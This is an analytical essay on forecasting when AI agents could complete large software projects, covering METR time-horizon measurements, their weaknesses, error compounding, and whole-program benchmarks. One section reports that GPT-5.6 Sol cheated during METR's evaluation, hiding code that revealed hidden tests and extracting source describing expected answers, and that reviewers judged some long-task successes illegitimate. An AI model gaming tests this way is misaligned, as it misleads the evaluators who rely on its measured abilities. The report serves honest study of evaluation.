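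The estimate for the 100-person-year project is much more speculative. METR's measurements span 14.4 doublings, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 12 hours, and the forecast extends the trend by about as many again. It also treats the project as a single task. METR counts only coherent work that people can't easily split, so 1,000 one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. If 100 people could finish the project in a year, and agents could divide and combine the work equally well, the relevant length might be one working year, or about 2,000 hours. AI would reach that length, 7.4 doublings away, in late 2027 on the fast trend or spring 2030 on the slow one. METR's tasks can't show which length is right, because none of them involves working with anyone else.

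### Where the measurements run out

METR warns on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. According to Metavert, only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person that long. METR has measured human times for just 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The other 26 have estimated times, so the scale is weakest in the range where the newest models score.

With so few long tasks, a handful of results can determine a model's measured time horizon. *How to game the METR plot* made this objection to the earlier suite, which had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered for leading models at the time. Solving one or two more of them lengthened a model's horizon significantly. Most were cybersecurity challenges and machine-learning problems, which AI companies train their models to do, so gains on them may not carry over to other software.

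Cheating has made the top of the scale harder still to read. METR (2026), in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In some tasks the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

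- Counting each cheating attempt as a failure, which is METR's usual practice, gives 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40.
- Discarding those attempts gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data.
- Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours.

The lowest and highest figures are 4.6 doublings apart, a gap that would take 13 months to cover on the fast trend and more than two and a half years on the slow one. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based partly on other benchmark scores and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a sensible way to judge one model, but a measurement interpreted using the trend adds little evidence for the trend.

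GPT-5.6 Sol was an extreme case of a wider problem. Metavert cites a METR report from May 2026 in which reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

Even with perfect data, equal proportional increases in task length may not be equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty for the AI systems barely rose from 2-minute to 30-minute tasks, then rose steadily. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

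GPT-4 was at the bottom of that easy stretch in 2023, and leading models had moved beyond it by early 2025. Some of the fast growth since 2023 may therefore reflect the tasks rather than the models. The tasks can't explain all of the growth, because the horizon kept doubling every three to five months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the more general point that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size, as the Celsius scale does. Without such units, it is very hard to establish that capability itself is growing exponentially.

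### What twelve hours of horizon means

In January 2026 Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, wrote a list of its limitations for METR. He thought many people overstated how precise the measurements were and drew conclusions the evidence did not fully support. For example, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, but Kwa said he did not know whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

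The trend is uncertain for reasons beyond statistical error. Time horizons, the lengths of task that AI can complete, differ between kinds of work by orders of magnitude. They are about as long for mathematics as for software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models interpret images poorly. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares several areas, including self-driving, and reports similar exponential trends at very different levels. Epoch AI points out that the same method applied to chess would have given computers of the early 1990s a horizon of hours or days, and nobody could have used that to predict when they would write software.

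A large software project mixes different kinds of work, so a single horizon may not describe it. An agent that writes code well may be unable to check a screen layout, and the project needs both.

Kwa also notes that a task's length does not always predict its difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success, although price should roughly follow the hours of work. Kwa says he still doesn't know why there was no correlation.

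How METR builds its tasks could also bias the results. Like most benchmark developers, it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two. The tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and AI companies can train models on any kind of task that a program can score. Kwa thinks it is hard to build scorable tasks that don't overstate real performance even slightly. He adds that people can't necessarily hand a model every task shorter than its time horizon, because some jobs need success rates above 98%.

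For very long tasks, the measure becomes ambiguous. A model with a three-year horizon might replace someone who works for three years with regular feedback from a manager, or someone who gets none. METR has no tasks with repeated human feedback, so its data can't distinguish between the two.

Kwa stands by the long-run trend, in which task length doubles every six to seven months, and by the straight-line extrapolation from it, which he says reaches month-long tasks in 2030. He considers these the paper's main results and thinks its limitations affect them much less than they affect the estimate for any particular model.

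### Whether the human times are too long

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin goes further and argues that nobody can draw meaningful conclusions from the measure. He objects that the tasks are contrived, that agents can recover from single mistakes, and that the environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it. Kwa and colleagues scored tasks for 16 such kinds of "messiness", and Witkin points out that no model in their study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. He also checked 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the original suite. Eleven had public solutions and another ten had public tasks, so models may have seen some of the material in training.

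Witkin mainly criticizes the estimates of how long the tasks take humans. Each HCAST task had only about three successful human attempts, mostly by people from METR staff's professional networks. METR paid them by the hour and offered bonuses for speed that most had little chance of winning. Witkin thinks this encouraged slow work. Epoch AI describes the opposite incentive, in which testers guessed quickly or gave up early to move on to tasks that paid better. The pay scheme could therefore have distorted the results in either direction.

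The clearest evidence that the times are too long comes from METR. On a small set of issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the code's maintainers. AI agents performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A task that takes a newcomer 12 hours might therefore take a maintainer between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours. METR accepts this reading and compares its tasks to the work of a new hire or a freelancer. People who know an existing system do most of the work on it, so the correction matters for software forecasts. At a doubling time of 130 days, it makes the forecast dates about 10 to 18 months later.

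Correcting every task length by the same factor would change the trend's level but not its slope. Witkin replies that the error probably varies with task length. A specialist couldn't finish very short tasks much faster but might finish long ones far faster, which would narrow the range of task lengths and lengthen the doubling time.

This effect is larger for the recent trend than for the long-run one. If the times are right for two-second tasks but ten times too long for twelve-hour tasks, the growth since 2019 is 11 doublings instead of 14.4, and the average doubling time is about 30% longer. This modest change supports Kwa's view that even errors related to task length would hardly affect the long-run trend. But if the times for twelve-hour tasks are too long by only a factor of two relative to those for one-hour tasks, the number of doublings between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6 falls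 from 3.6 to 2.6, and the doubling time over that year rises from under 100 days to about 135. Kwa reports a similar worry from his colleague Tom Cunningham, who noted that most of the longer tasks have no measured human times, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

Witkin is also right that METR's confidence intervals leave out uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. Kwa and colleagues examined this uncertainty separately by multiplying each task's length by a random factor, and the projected date hardly changed. That test covers errors that are independent from task to task, but not a systematic error in the times for long tasks.

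METR has further reasons to trust the slope. If a suite's tasks happen to be easy, they overstate every model's horizon, so most of the error cancels when METR compares models. Models succeeded less often on the messier tasks but improved at a similar pace, with no sign of a plateau. The horizons METR measured in other areas of work also grew exponentially. The growth is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one set of tasks, though none of these checks included projects lasting months.

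### Whether the horizons are too short

Another argument is that METR underestimates the models by holding them to a standard that people don't meet. Its human testers succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts on the HCAST and research tasks, and Epoch AI puts their success rate on one-hour tasks at about 50%. Requiring a model to succeed half the time on a month-long task may demand more than most people could do under the same conditions.

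The alternative is to find the task length at which the model stops being more reliable than people, which is where the two logistic curves cross. This can be far beyond the 50% horizon. Suppose a model has a horizon of 5 hours and a β of 1, while people succeed half the time on one-hour tasks but lose reliability more slowly as tasks get longer. If the human β is 0.5, the curves cross at 25 hours, and the model is more reliable on everything shorter. As models improve on long tasks, their curves become flatter and the crossing point moves quickly to longer tasks. Once a model's curve is as flat as the human one and starts higher, the curves never cross, and the horizon measured this way is infinite. This measure could therefore rise much faster than METR's.

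This is a fair comparison for an employer choosing between a person and a model, but it needs better human data than METR has. In the example, a human β of 0.3 would put the crossing at 10 hours, while 0.8 would put it above 3,000 hours. METR's testers also failed for reasons that are weak evidence of the tasks' difficulty, such as boredom, interruptions or a lack of the right expertise.

Kwa mentions two smaller choices that keep the measured horizons down. METR ignores failed attempts when it sets a task's length, although someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take longer than that. It also uses the geometric mean, and the ordinary average would make the tasks about 25% longer. That increase is small compared with the 5- to 18-fold difference between contractors and maintainers.

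### Whether the slope will last

All the dates in the table assume a constant doubling time. One reason to expect it to shrink is that someone who can manage a six-month project can probably manage a seven-month one, while moving from one-hour to two-hour tasks may require new skills. A system that could do everything people can do would have no finite horizon, so the trend would have to bend upwards before such a system existed.

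In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) built this possibility into the forecast behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. They started from a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% probability that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last, 45% that the time would stay the same, and 10% that each would take 10% longer.

A small, steady change in the doubling time can move the forecast by years. If the current doubling takes 130 days and each later one takes 10% less time, all future doublings together take no more than 130/0.1 = 1,300 days, so the horizon becomes infinite in about three and a half years. The forecast date for the 100-person-year project then moves from early 2031 to late 2028. If each doubling takes 10% longer instead, the date is around the start of 2036. METR's data can't yet distinguish between these cases. Kwa gives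 an example from a later model by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Changing the one parameter that sets how the difficulty of doublings changes can move that model's date for an automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

Lifland and Jurkovic also disagreed about how long a horizon would be enough. Their target was an AI that could do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. Jurkovic's central estimate of the horizon it would need was a month and a half. Lifland's was 10 years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years, a range of almost 14 doublings. He would have estimated six months if METR had used real work and timed the best engineers, so he made his estimate 20 times longer to account for those differences.

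Data from real work are starting to appear. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, on OpenAI's internal work, its models completed much shorter tasks at 80% reliability than extrapolations of METR's trend implied, and that task length grew much more slowly between June and October 2026. Four months is about one doubling at the recent pace, so the slower growth is weak evidence about the long-run trend, but the gap in task length is harder to dismiss. The gap also fits a caution from Epoch AI, which found that several measures of capability improved faster after the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, but that these measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

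The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes a November 2026 METR investigation that found benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

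## Why large projects are harder than their size suggests

Throughput and time-horizon forecasts both treat a large project as more of the same work, but software engineers have argued since the 1970s that a project's difficulty grows faster than its size. Only some of their reasons apply to AI agents as well as people.

### The cost of coordination

The classic argument comes from Fred Brooks, who managed the development of an IBM operating system in the 1960s and wrote about it in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). If everyone on a project has to coordinate with everyone else, a team of n people has n(n−1)/2 lines of communication. A team of 5 has 10, and a team of 50 has 1,225, over 120 times as many for ten times the people.

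If each pair has to talk for one hour a week, each person spends four hours a week talking on the team of five and would spend 49 on the team of 50, which is more than a normal working week. Companies avoid this by dividing people into smaller teams. Ten teams of five whose leaders talk to one another have only 145 pairs, 100 within the teams and 45 among the leaders. But news of a change then has to pass through two leaders before it reaches an engineer on another team, and it may arrive late or not at all.

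Brooks's formula is therefore an upper limit, but real teams seem to have some of this overhead. The blog post *Software diseconomies of scale* quotes a study of open-source projects in which Ingo Scholtes, Pavlin Mavrodiev and Frank Schweitzer found that productivity fell as teams grew.

An agent can instantly copy its notes to a thousand others, but each one still has to read them and work out which parts matter. The formula also counts pairs of software components, so 10 components form 45 pairs and 100 form 4,950. Good design keeps most pairs from affecting each other, but someone has to know which ones still do. An agent that writes all the code itself doesn't have to coordinate with others, but it still faces this problem. Carlini's compiler had this problem at 100,000 lines, when new features kept breaking old ones.

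### Whether effort grows faster than size

COCOMO, the formula that priced the Linux kernel at $1.47 billion, sums up these difficulties in one exponent. Barry Boehm published it in 1981. In its basic form,

effort = a × size^b

where effort is in person-months, size is in thousands of lines, and a and b depend on the kind of project. Boehm set b at 1.05 for small teams working on familiar problems and at 1.20 for software that has to fit tight constraints, such as the controls of an aircraft. If b were 1, a hundred times the code would take a hundred times the effort. With 1.05 it takes 126 times the effort, and with 1.20 it takes 251 times. Engineers call this a diseconomy of scale.

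Diseconomies of scale have a modest effect on a throughput forecast. At the price per line of Carlini's compiler, the kernel's 40 million lines would cost $8 million. An exponent of 1.05 raises that to about $11 million, and an exponent of 1.20 to about $27 million. Boehm fitted his exponents to human teams, so they may not apply to agents, but the kernel still looks very cheap even with the higher one.

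Researchers also disagree about whether b is above 1. *(Dis)economies of Scale in Business Software Systems Development and Enhancement Projects* describes rising unit costs as the common belief in the field. Banker and Kemerer (1989), in *Scale Economies in New Software Development*, tried to reconcile the two sides with a model that allows both increasing and decreasing returns. In such a model, unit costs can fall at first, as a project spreads the cost of its tools and setup over more code, and rise later, as coordination takes more effort. Comstock, Jiang and Davies, in *Economies and Diseconomies of Scale in Software Development*, still found no consensus on whether economies or diseconomies exist in general, or on how project size, team size and productivity are related.

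Researchers using broadly similar data disagreed about economies of scale in software, and in 2002 Barbara Kitchenham attributed much of the disagreement to their statistical methods. The data may also make large projects look easier than they are, because managers may put their best people on the largest projects and a database of completed projects leaves out the ones that collapsed.

This dispute matters less for time-horizon forecasts, because they measure projects in person-hours. If a project took 100 person-years, including 30 of meetings, the meetings are already in the total. Large projects would make these forecasts wrong only if an agent's chance of success fell with project length in a way the measured trend does not capture.

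### How small errors add up

If every step has to be right and errors are independent, a task of n steps succeeds with probability p^n, where p is the accuracy per step. At 99% accuracy, a 50-step task succeeds about 60% of the time, but a 1,000-step task succeeds less than 0.01% of the time. Raising the accuracy to 99.9% increases the success rate of the 1,000-step task to 37%, but a 10,000-step task still succeeds less than 0.01% of the time.

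The same arithmetic can support optimism. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses it to show that a model with accuracy p per step can complete ln(s)/ln(p) steps with success rate s. For a 50% success rate, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%. An improvement of less than one percentage point would barely show on a benchmark of short questions, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer.

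Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this idea to METR's data. He replaced steps with minutes of human working time and assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute. This is a constant hazard rate, the pattern of radioactive decay. If h is the 50% time horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

so h is a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The horizon for any other success rate p is h × ln(p)/ln(0.5). The table applies this to a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a doubling time of 130 days.

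| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Task length | Delay until this horizon reaches 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 | 3.9 hours | 7 months |
| 90% | 0.15 | 1.8 hours | 1 year |
| 99% | 1/69 | 10 minutes | 2.2 years |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 1 minute | 3.4 years |

By eye, Ord's curve fitted the results roughly as well as METR's, with one adjustable number instead of two. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which failing any one fails the whole task, and that agents recover poorly from their mistakes. People did better on long tasks than his model predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, from which the model would predict a 6% success rate on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%.

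### What Claude Opus 4.5 shows

Ord's constant-hazard model predicts that the 80% horizon should be 0.32 of the 50% horizon, but the ratio in METR's data is lower. Kwa and colleagues had already found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, a ratio of 0.17 to 0.25. The ratio for Claude Opus 4.5 was lower still, at 0.09. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports METR's figures as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. Ord's model would have predicted 93 minutes at 80%.

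The mismatch shows that one half-life does not describe the model's results across METR's tasks. Opus 4.5 failed more of the short tasks and completed more of the long ones than a single failure rate would predict. The size of the mismatch is much less certain, because the 95% interval for the 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Thomas Kwa later gave an 80% horizon of 42 minutes for what he thought was the same model on METR's newer suite, which makes the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon about 0.14.

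METR also reads both horizons from one curve with two adjustable numbers instead of measuring each separately, and it warns that success on very long tasks can flatten the curve and so lower the 80% horizon. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026), to which Kwa was replying, uses a different statistical model and gets very different answers. It puts the 80% horizon for the same AI model at about 110 minutes on a task of average difficulty for its length, but only about 5 minutes on a task picked at random. The second estimate is lower because hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy tasks raise it.

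In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a curve with an extra parameter for how the failure rate changes over time. For every model, the fitted rate fell as the task went on, and Ord concluded that agents are more likely to fail early in a task than late. He was puzzled that the fitted parameter for Opus 4.5 was similar to the other models', since an unusual value would have explained its wide gap.

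The failure rate can also appear to fall when tasks differ in difficulty, as Ord mentioned in a footnote to his first paper. Suppose the agent has a half-life of 29 minutes on 40% of tasks and 18 hours on the other 60%. Its failure rate stays constant within each task, but across all tasks it succeeds 80% of the time at 27 minutes and 50% of the time at 4 hours 49 minutes, the same figures METR reported for Opus 4.5. The rate seems to fall because almost all successes on longer tasks come from the easier kind.

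Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this ambiguity is general. Whenever the 80% horizon on a curve like METR's is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, the curve could have come either from a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates or from tasks in which the failure rate rises. More data of the same kind would not distinguish between these two explanations.

Running the same task repeatedly can help show whether the failure rate changes during a task. If each task has its own constant failure rate, doubling the length squares the chance of success, so two runs at a one-hour task should both succeed as often as a single run succeeds at two-hour tasks. If failure becomes more likely as the work goes on, the matching length is below two hours. For the typical leading model, Zhao's main estimates of that length are about 1.3 hours on METR's older suite and 1.4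 on the newer one. None of the main analyses found that any model's failure rate fell as the work went on.

The evidence for a rising rate is weaker. On the newer suite, it disappears when Zhao uses only tasks that METR had timed people on. Another possible explanation is that a ten-hour task is more than ten times as hard for an agent as a one-hour task, even if the agent doesn't get worse as it works. The repeated runs clearly show that tasks of the same length differ a great deal in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian report that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

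The time horizon that matters for software that has to work nearly every time is very uncertain. If the hazard rate is constant, Opus 4.5's 50% horizon implies a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes. The type of curve METR uses, drawn through the model's 50% and 80% horizons, implies about 7 seconds. METR could not check either figure with its present tasks. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with errors in well under 1% of the tasks.

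### Lengthening the same task

Experiments that change only the length of a task avoid some of these problems. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared 36 combinations of model and task. A constant failure rate per step fit the results best in 28 of them. In most of the rest, strong models stayed almost perfect up to a critical length and then failed. A forecaster who tested those models only on shorter versions would have seen no decline to extrapolate. The kind of task also mattered almost as much as the model.

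In an even simpler test, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, named one word per turn, and asked for a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but within 15 turns the chance of getting every turn right had fallen below 50% for even the best of those answering without written reasoning. If accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, that chance would have taken 69 turns to fall that far.

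Accuracy fell partly because the models' own earlier mistakes remained in their input. Planting wrong totals in earlier turns made later answers worse, and larger models were no more resistant. Models that reason before answering did not have this weakness. Reasoning also let them complete far more steps in a single turn, over 2,100 for GPT-5. Today's coding agents reason as they work, so this kind of decline in accuracy is probably not what limits them.

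### What repair changes

The p^n formula assumes that the agent never corrects its errors. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten of them. Then only 0.1% of steps leave an uncorrected error, and a task of 1,000 steps succeeds 37% of the time instead of almost never. If the agent repairs 99 out of 100 mistakes, the task succeeds 90% of the time. Better checking can therefore increase the length of task an agent can complete as much as a better model can.

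*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes an extreme case, a 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle that takes 1,048,575 moves. Without error correction, a system would need to average fewer than one error per 1.5 million moves to have even a 50% chance of finishing. The system in the paper generated each move several times, chose among the answers by vote, and finished without an error.

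Voting can greatly reduce errors. If a model chooses between one right and one wrong answer and is right 99% of the time, a system that accepts the first answer to get three votes ahead has a 1/(1 + 99³) chance of accepting the wrong one, or about one in a million. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If the model misreads a certain position every time, the system will accept the wrong answer.

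Mistakes in a puzzle are also unusually easy to correct, because each move has one right answer and the system always has access to the exact position. Compiler errors and failed tests give programmers similar feedback, and agents have learned to use it. When Kwa and colleagues read the records of failed attempts, they found that newer models were much better at adapting after a mistake, whereas GPT-4 tended to repeat the action that had failed. Agents still struggled when feedback was unclear or they had to find information themselves.

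In large projects, many errors become harder to fix the longer they go unnoticed. An engineer who misunderstands what customers need, or chooses an unsuitable way to store data, can write code that passes every test for months. By the time anyone notices the mistake, thousands of lines of code depend on it. Whether agents can manage large projects therefore depends less on how many errors they make than on how soon they notice the ones that become hard to fix.

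### Newman's two projects

Steve Newman, a programmer who helped create Google Docs, thinks large projects also require skills that small ones don't. He compares two of his own projects in *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, on his blog Second Thoughts.

The smaller was Writely, which later became Google Docs. Three people built the first version in four months in 2005, about one person-year of work. Parts of it were hard, such as merging changes from several people editing the same document. But the three could keep the whole system in their heads. They fixed problems as they came up and did not worry about the long-term consequences of their decisions.

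The larger was Scalyr, a system for searching huge volumes of server logs. Dozens of engineers worked on it over ten years, roughly 100 person-years in all. Newman lists work there that Writely had never required:

- With thousands of servers, the team could not fix faults one at a time. Someone had to look through a month of incidents, see a pattern, and find one safe change that would remove a whole category of them.
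- After the largest customer left, the company spent months deciding what its real advantage was. It then rebuilt parts of the system over several years, in steps small enough for the team to handle, and tested its riskiest assumptions early.
- Small changes to the code could ruin performance across all the servers. To find out why, engineers had to judge which few points in the system to record, since recording everything would have produced too much data to use.

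Newman says his 2005 self could not have done this. He learned how over years at Google and Scalyr, and he doubts that an AI system able to complete one-year projects would have the skills for much larger ones. He thinks current systems lack three general abilities: picking out the relevant details from a large amount of information, continuing to learn on the job, and noticing which of their own methods are not working.

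He also objects to dividing a project into tasks at all. An engineer learns more about the problem by finishing each piece, and twenty small discoveries may eventually change the whole design. If a separate agent does each piece and then loses its memory, nobody accumulates that knowledge.

Two projects from one career are weak evidence, and they differ in more than size. Writely was a first version, while Scalyr was a live service with customers, so some of the extra skills may be needed to run a business on software rather than to write a lot of it. A reader who does language-model research replied to Newman that most projects in that field take only three or four months, so automating them might not require the skills that larger projects need. But most important software becomes a live service, and Newman's list is hard to dismiss for software of that kind.

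### Cotra's case for splitting the work

Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report and now works at METR, made nearly the opposite argument in early 2026. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she observes that longer human tasks are easier to divide. Nobody could usefully split an hour of debugging among several people, because each action depends on the one before. A one-day job, such as writing a simple browser game, has parts, but they keep affecting one another. A month's work can be divided into pieces, and teams nearly always divide work that takes years.

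Most projects that take many person-months might then be, in Cotra's phrase, "a bunch of few-week tasks in a trenchcoat". If that were entirely true, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. Some would spend their 80 hours planning and assigning work, others would carry it out, and all would keep records good enough that no single agent had to understand the whole project.

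Cotra doubts that splitting a large project into written tickets will fully work. People do better when they understand the whole project, and tickets do not capture all of that understanding. She suggests that splitting a six-month project so cleanly that workers need no wider understanding might itself take two months. However, agents are cheap and do not tire, so they can write far more documentation than any human team would.

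Her own example implies a higher threshold. The plan takes two months, or about 330 working hours, so an agent limited to 80-hour tasks could carry out the pieces but not make the plan. Whether larger projects need a still longer horizon depends on whether planning can also be divided. If it can, 330 hours may be enough for a project of any size. But if someone always has to hold the whole design in mind, the required horizon keeps growing with the project, as Newman would expect.

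Compounding errors also limit her argument. A project of 100 person-years contains 2,500 pieces of 80 hours each. If agents complete each piece correctly 90% of the time and nobody checks, the chance that all 2,500 are right is effectively zero. If each piece is reliably checked and failures are random, agents would need only about 2,800 attempts in total. But METR's repeated runs suggest that agents often fail the same task every time. If agents can never do the failing tenth, 250 pieces remain however often they try. Pieces that are correct on their own may also not fit together.

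### What would separate the two views

Cotra reports a METR colleague's testable conjecture that the calendar time a large team needs is a better measure of difficulty than the time one person would need alone. The two are nearly equal for METR's tasks, which mostly take a day or less, but a team can finish a year of one person's work in much less than a year. If he is right, horizons measured in solo time should rise sharply once agents can handle a few weeks of work. There should be no such rise if, as Newman argues, each larger size of project brings new obstacles.

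A sudden rise in measured horizons would be only indirect evidence, since better models could also cause it. A direct test would hold the model fixed and vary the size of the project. Agents that reliably finish 80-hour tasks would get projects of 800 and 8,000 hours that human teams are known to be able to divide, with enough computing time and no human help with planning. If Cotra is right, the success rate would stay roughly level as the projects grew, whereas if Newman is right, it would fall.

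Giving some of the agents a plan written by experienced engineers would show why agents fail at large projects. If they succeeded with the human plan and failed with their own, the problem would be dividing the work, which is what Cotra most doubts they can do. If they failed with both, the more likely cause would be knowledge lost between tasks. The projects would also have to last long enough for early design decisions to matter, for example with requirements that change halfway through.

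## What happens when agents build whole programs

Whole-program benchmarks are the closest thing so far to a direct test of project size. An agent starts with an empty folder and builds a complete program, which is scored by tests that run it. Researchers released several of these benchmarks in 2026, and their results seem to contradict each other. The best model completed none of the 200 programs in one benchmark, while a later model from the same company completed two-thirds of the 186 in another.

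### MirrorCode and the gotree case

Epoch AI and METR built MirrorCode to find the largest software project that AI can complete on its own. Rein's *MirrorCode* (2026) announced preliminary results in April, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced the full benchmark in June. The benchmark has 25 target command-line programs, ranging from small Unix utilities to interpreters and bioinformatics tools. For each one, the agent receives the documentation, some of the test cases and a copy of the program that it can run but not open. It has to write its own version without internet access or third-party code.

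MirrorCode counts a program as solved only if the agent's version passes every test by printing exactly what the original program prints. Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests. The agent can run about two-thirds of them as often as it likes, but the rest are hidden, so an agent that only stored the expected answers would fail. Scoring runs on a separate system without the original, so the agent's version can't secretly call it. Epoch AI also explicitly told agents to cheat, and none succeeded.

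Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* page highlights the result for gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI believes a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251. The best AI versions passed all but one of the 2,001 tests, failing on a rarely used command for editing dates. Under MirrorCode's rule that is a failure, but Epoch AI reasonably calls it near-perfect.

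At 40 hours a week, the estimated human time is 80 to 680 hours, or 7 to 57 times the 12-hour time horizon that METR measured for the slightly older Opus 4.6. On a METR-style curve with a β of 1, a model with that horizon would complete an 80-hour task 13% of the time and a 680-hour task less than 2% of the time. The agent's success suggests that time horizons can understate what an agent will do when it has a finished program to imitate and tests to run. But one success does not refute the curve, especially since Epoch AI chose a striking example and estimated the human time rather than measuring it.

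The price was about 1.6 cents per line of the original, compared with 20 cents a line for Carlini's compiler. Results on MirrorCode's larger programs don't support extrapolating the 1.6-cent figure to the Linux kernel's 40 million lines, which would give about $630,000. On one of the largest programs, a single run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600, with no human involved. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that every model reliably rebuilt small programs but none solved any of the largest ones.

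Across the benchmark, Opus 4.7 solved 56% of tasks, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%. Ten of the 25 programs are in the small category. If every program carries equal weight, those ten account for at most 40 of Opus 4.7's 56 percentage points, so it also solved the equivalent of about four or more of the other 15. Models typically passed at least 90% of the tests even on programs they did not solve. Clark (2026), in his newsletter Import AI, quotes the benchmark team's estimate that leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

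The target programs are open-source, so models have probably seen their code in training. Epoch AI checked for signs that models had memorized the programs. Models rebuilt several programs without such signs and failed to rebuild some with them. Memorization was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for success, but it may still have raised the scores. A model could remember how a program is organised even if it can't recite the code, and remembering this would help with the hardest part of the task.

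Epoch AI's current leaderboard uses a more demanding set-up, so its scores can't be compared with the launch figures. It drops the small programs and has models rebuild each of the other 15 in two languages, usually Go and Ada. Models are trained on much less Ada code, so they can't copy as much from memory. Each task gets three attempts, each limited to 10 billion tokens and seven days. The time limit would have stopped the 19-day run before it was half finished.

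### ProgramBench

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2026) set almost the same task on a larger scale. For each of 200 open-source programs, it gave agents only the documentation and a compiled copy that they could run but not read. The originals range from 212 to 2.7 million lines of code, with a median of 8,635, and include the video tool FFmpeg, the database SQLite and the PHP interpreter. An agent wrote the tests by trying out each program and recording how it behaved. The median program has 770 tests, and all tests were hidden from the agents being tested.

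None of the nine models fully resolved any program. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of programs, or six of the 200. Opus 4.6 reached that threshold on 2.5% of programs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 1.6%, while the other six models never reached it. Models scored highest on small utilities and lowest on systems like FFmpeg and PHP, and the order of difficulty was broadly the same for every model.

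The tests check some programs much less thoroughly than others. In a sample of 100 programs, they ran an average of 80% of the original program's lines, but only 47% for FFmpeg, so even a perfect score there would leave more than half of the code untested. Yang and colleagues therefore treat a failed test as proof of a fault, but a passed suite as weaker evidence of correctness. They also did not measure speed or memory use, so a copy could pass every test and still be far too slow to use.

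### Building from a written specification

Two benchmarks from October 2026 give the agent a document instead of a program to copy. For one of them, *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026), software engineers worked with language models to write 186 specifications, each based on a real open-source project. The median specification is about 17,000 characters, or roughly 2,800 words, and the median original project has about 7,400 lines of code. An agent gets the specification, an empty folder and four hours, with no internet access. A fresh machine then installs the agent's program and runs the hidden tests, and a single failure means the task counts as unsolved.

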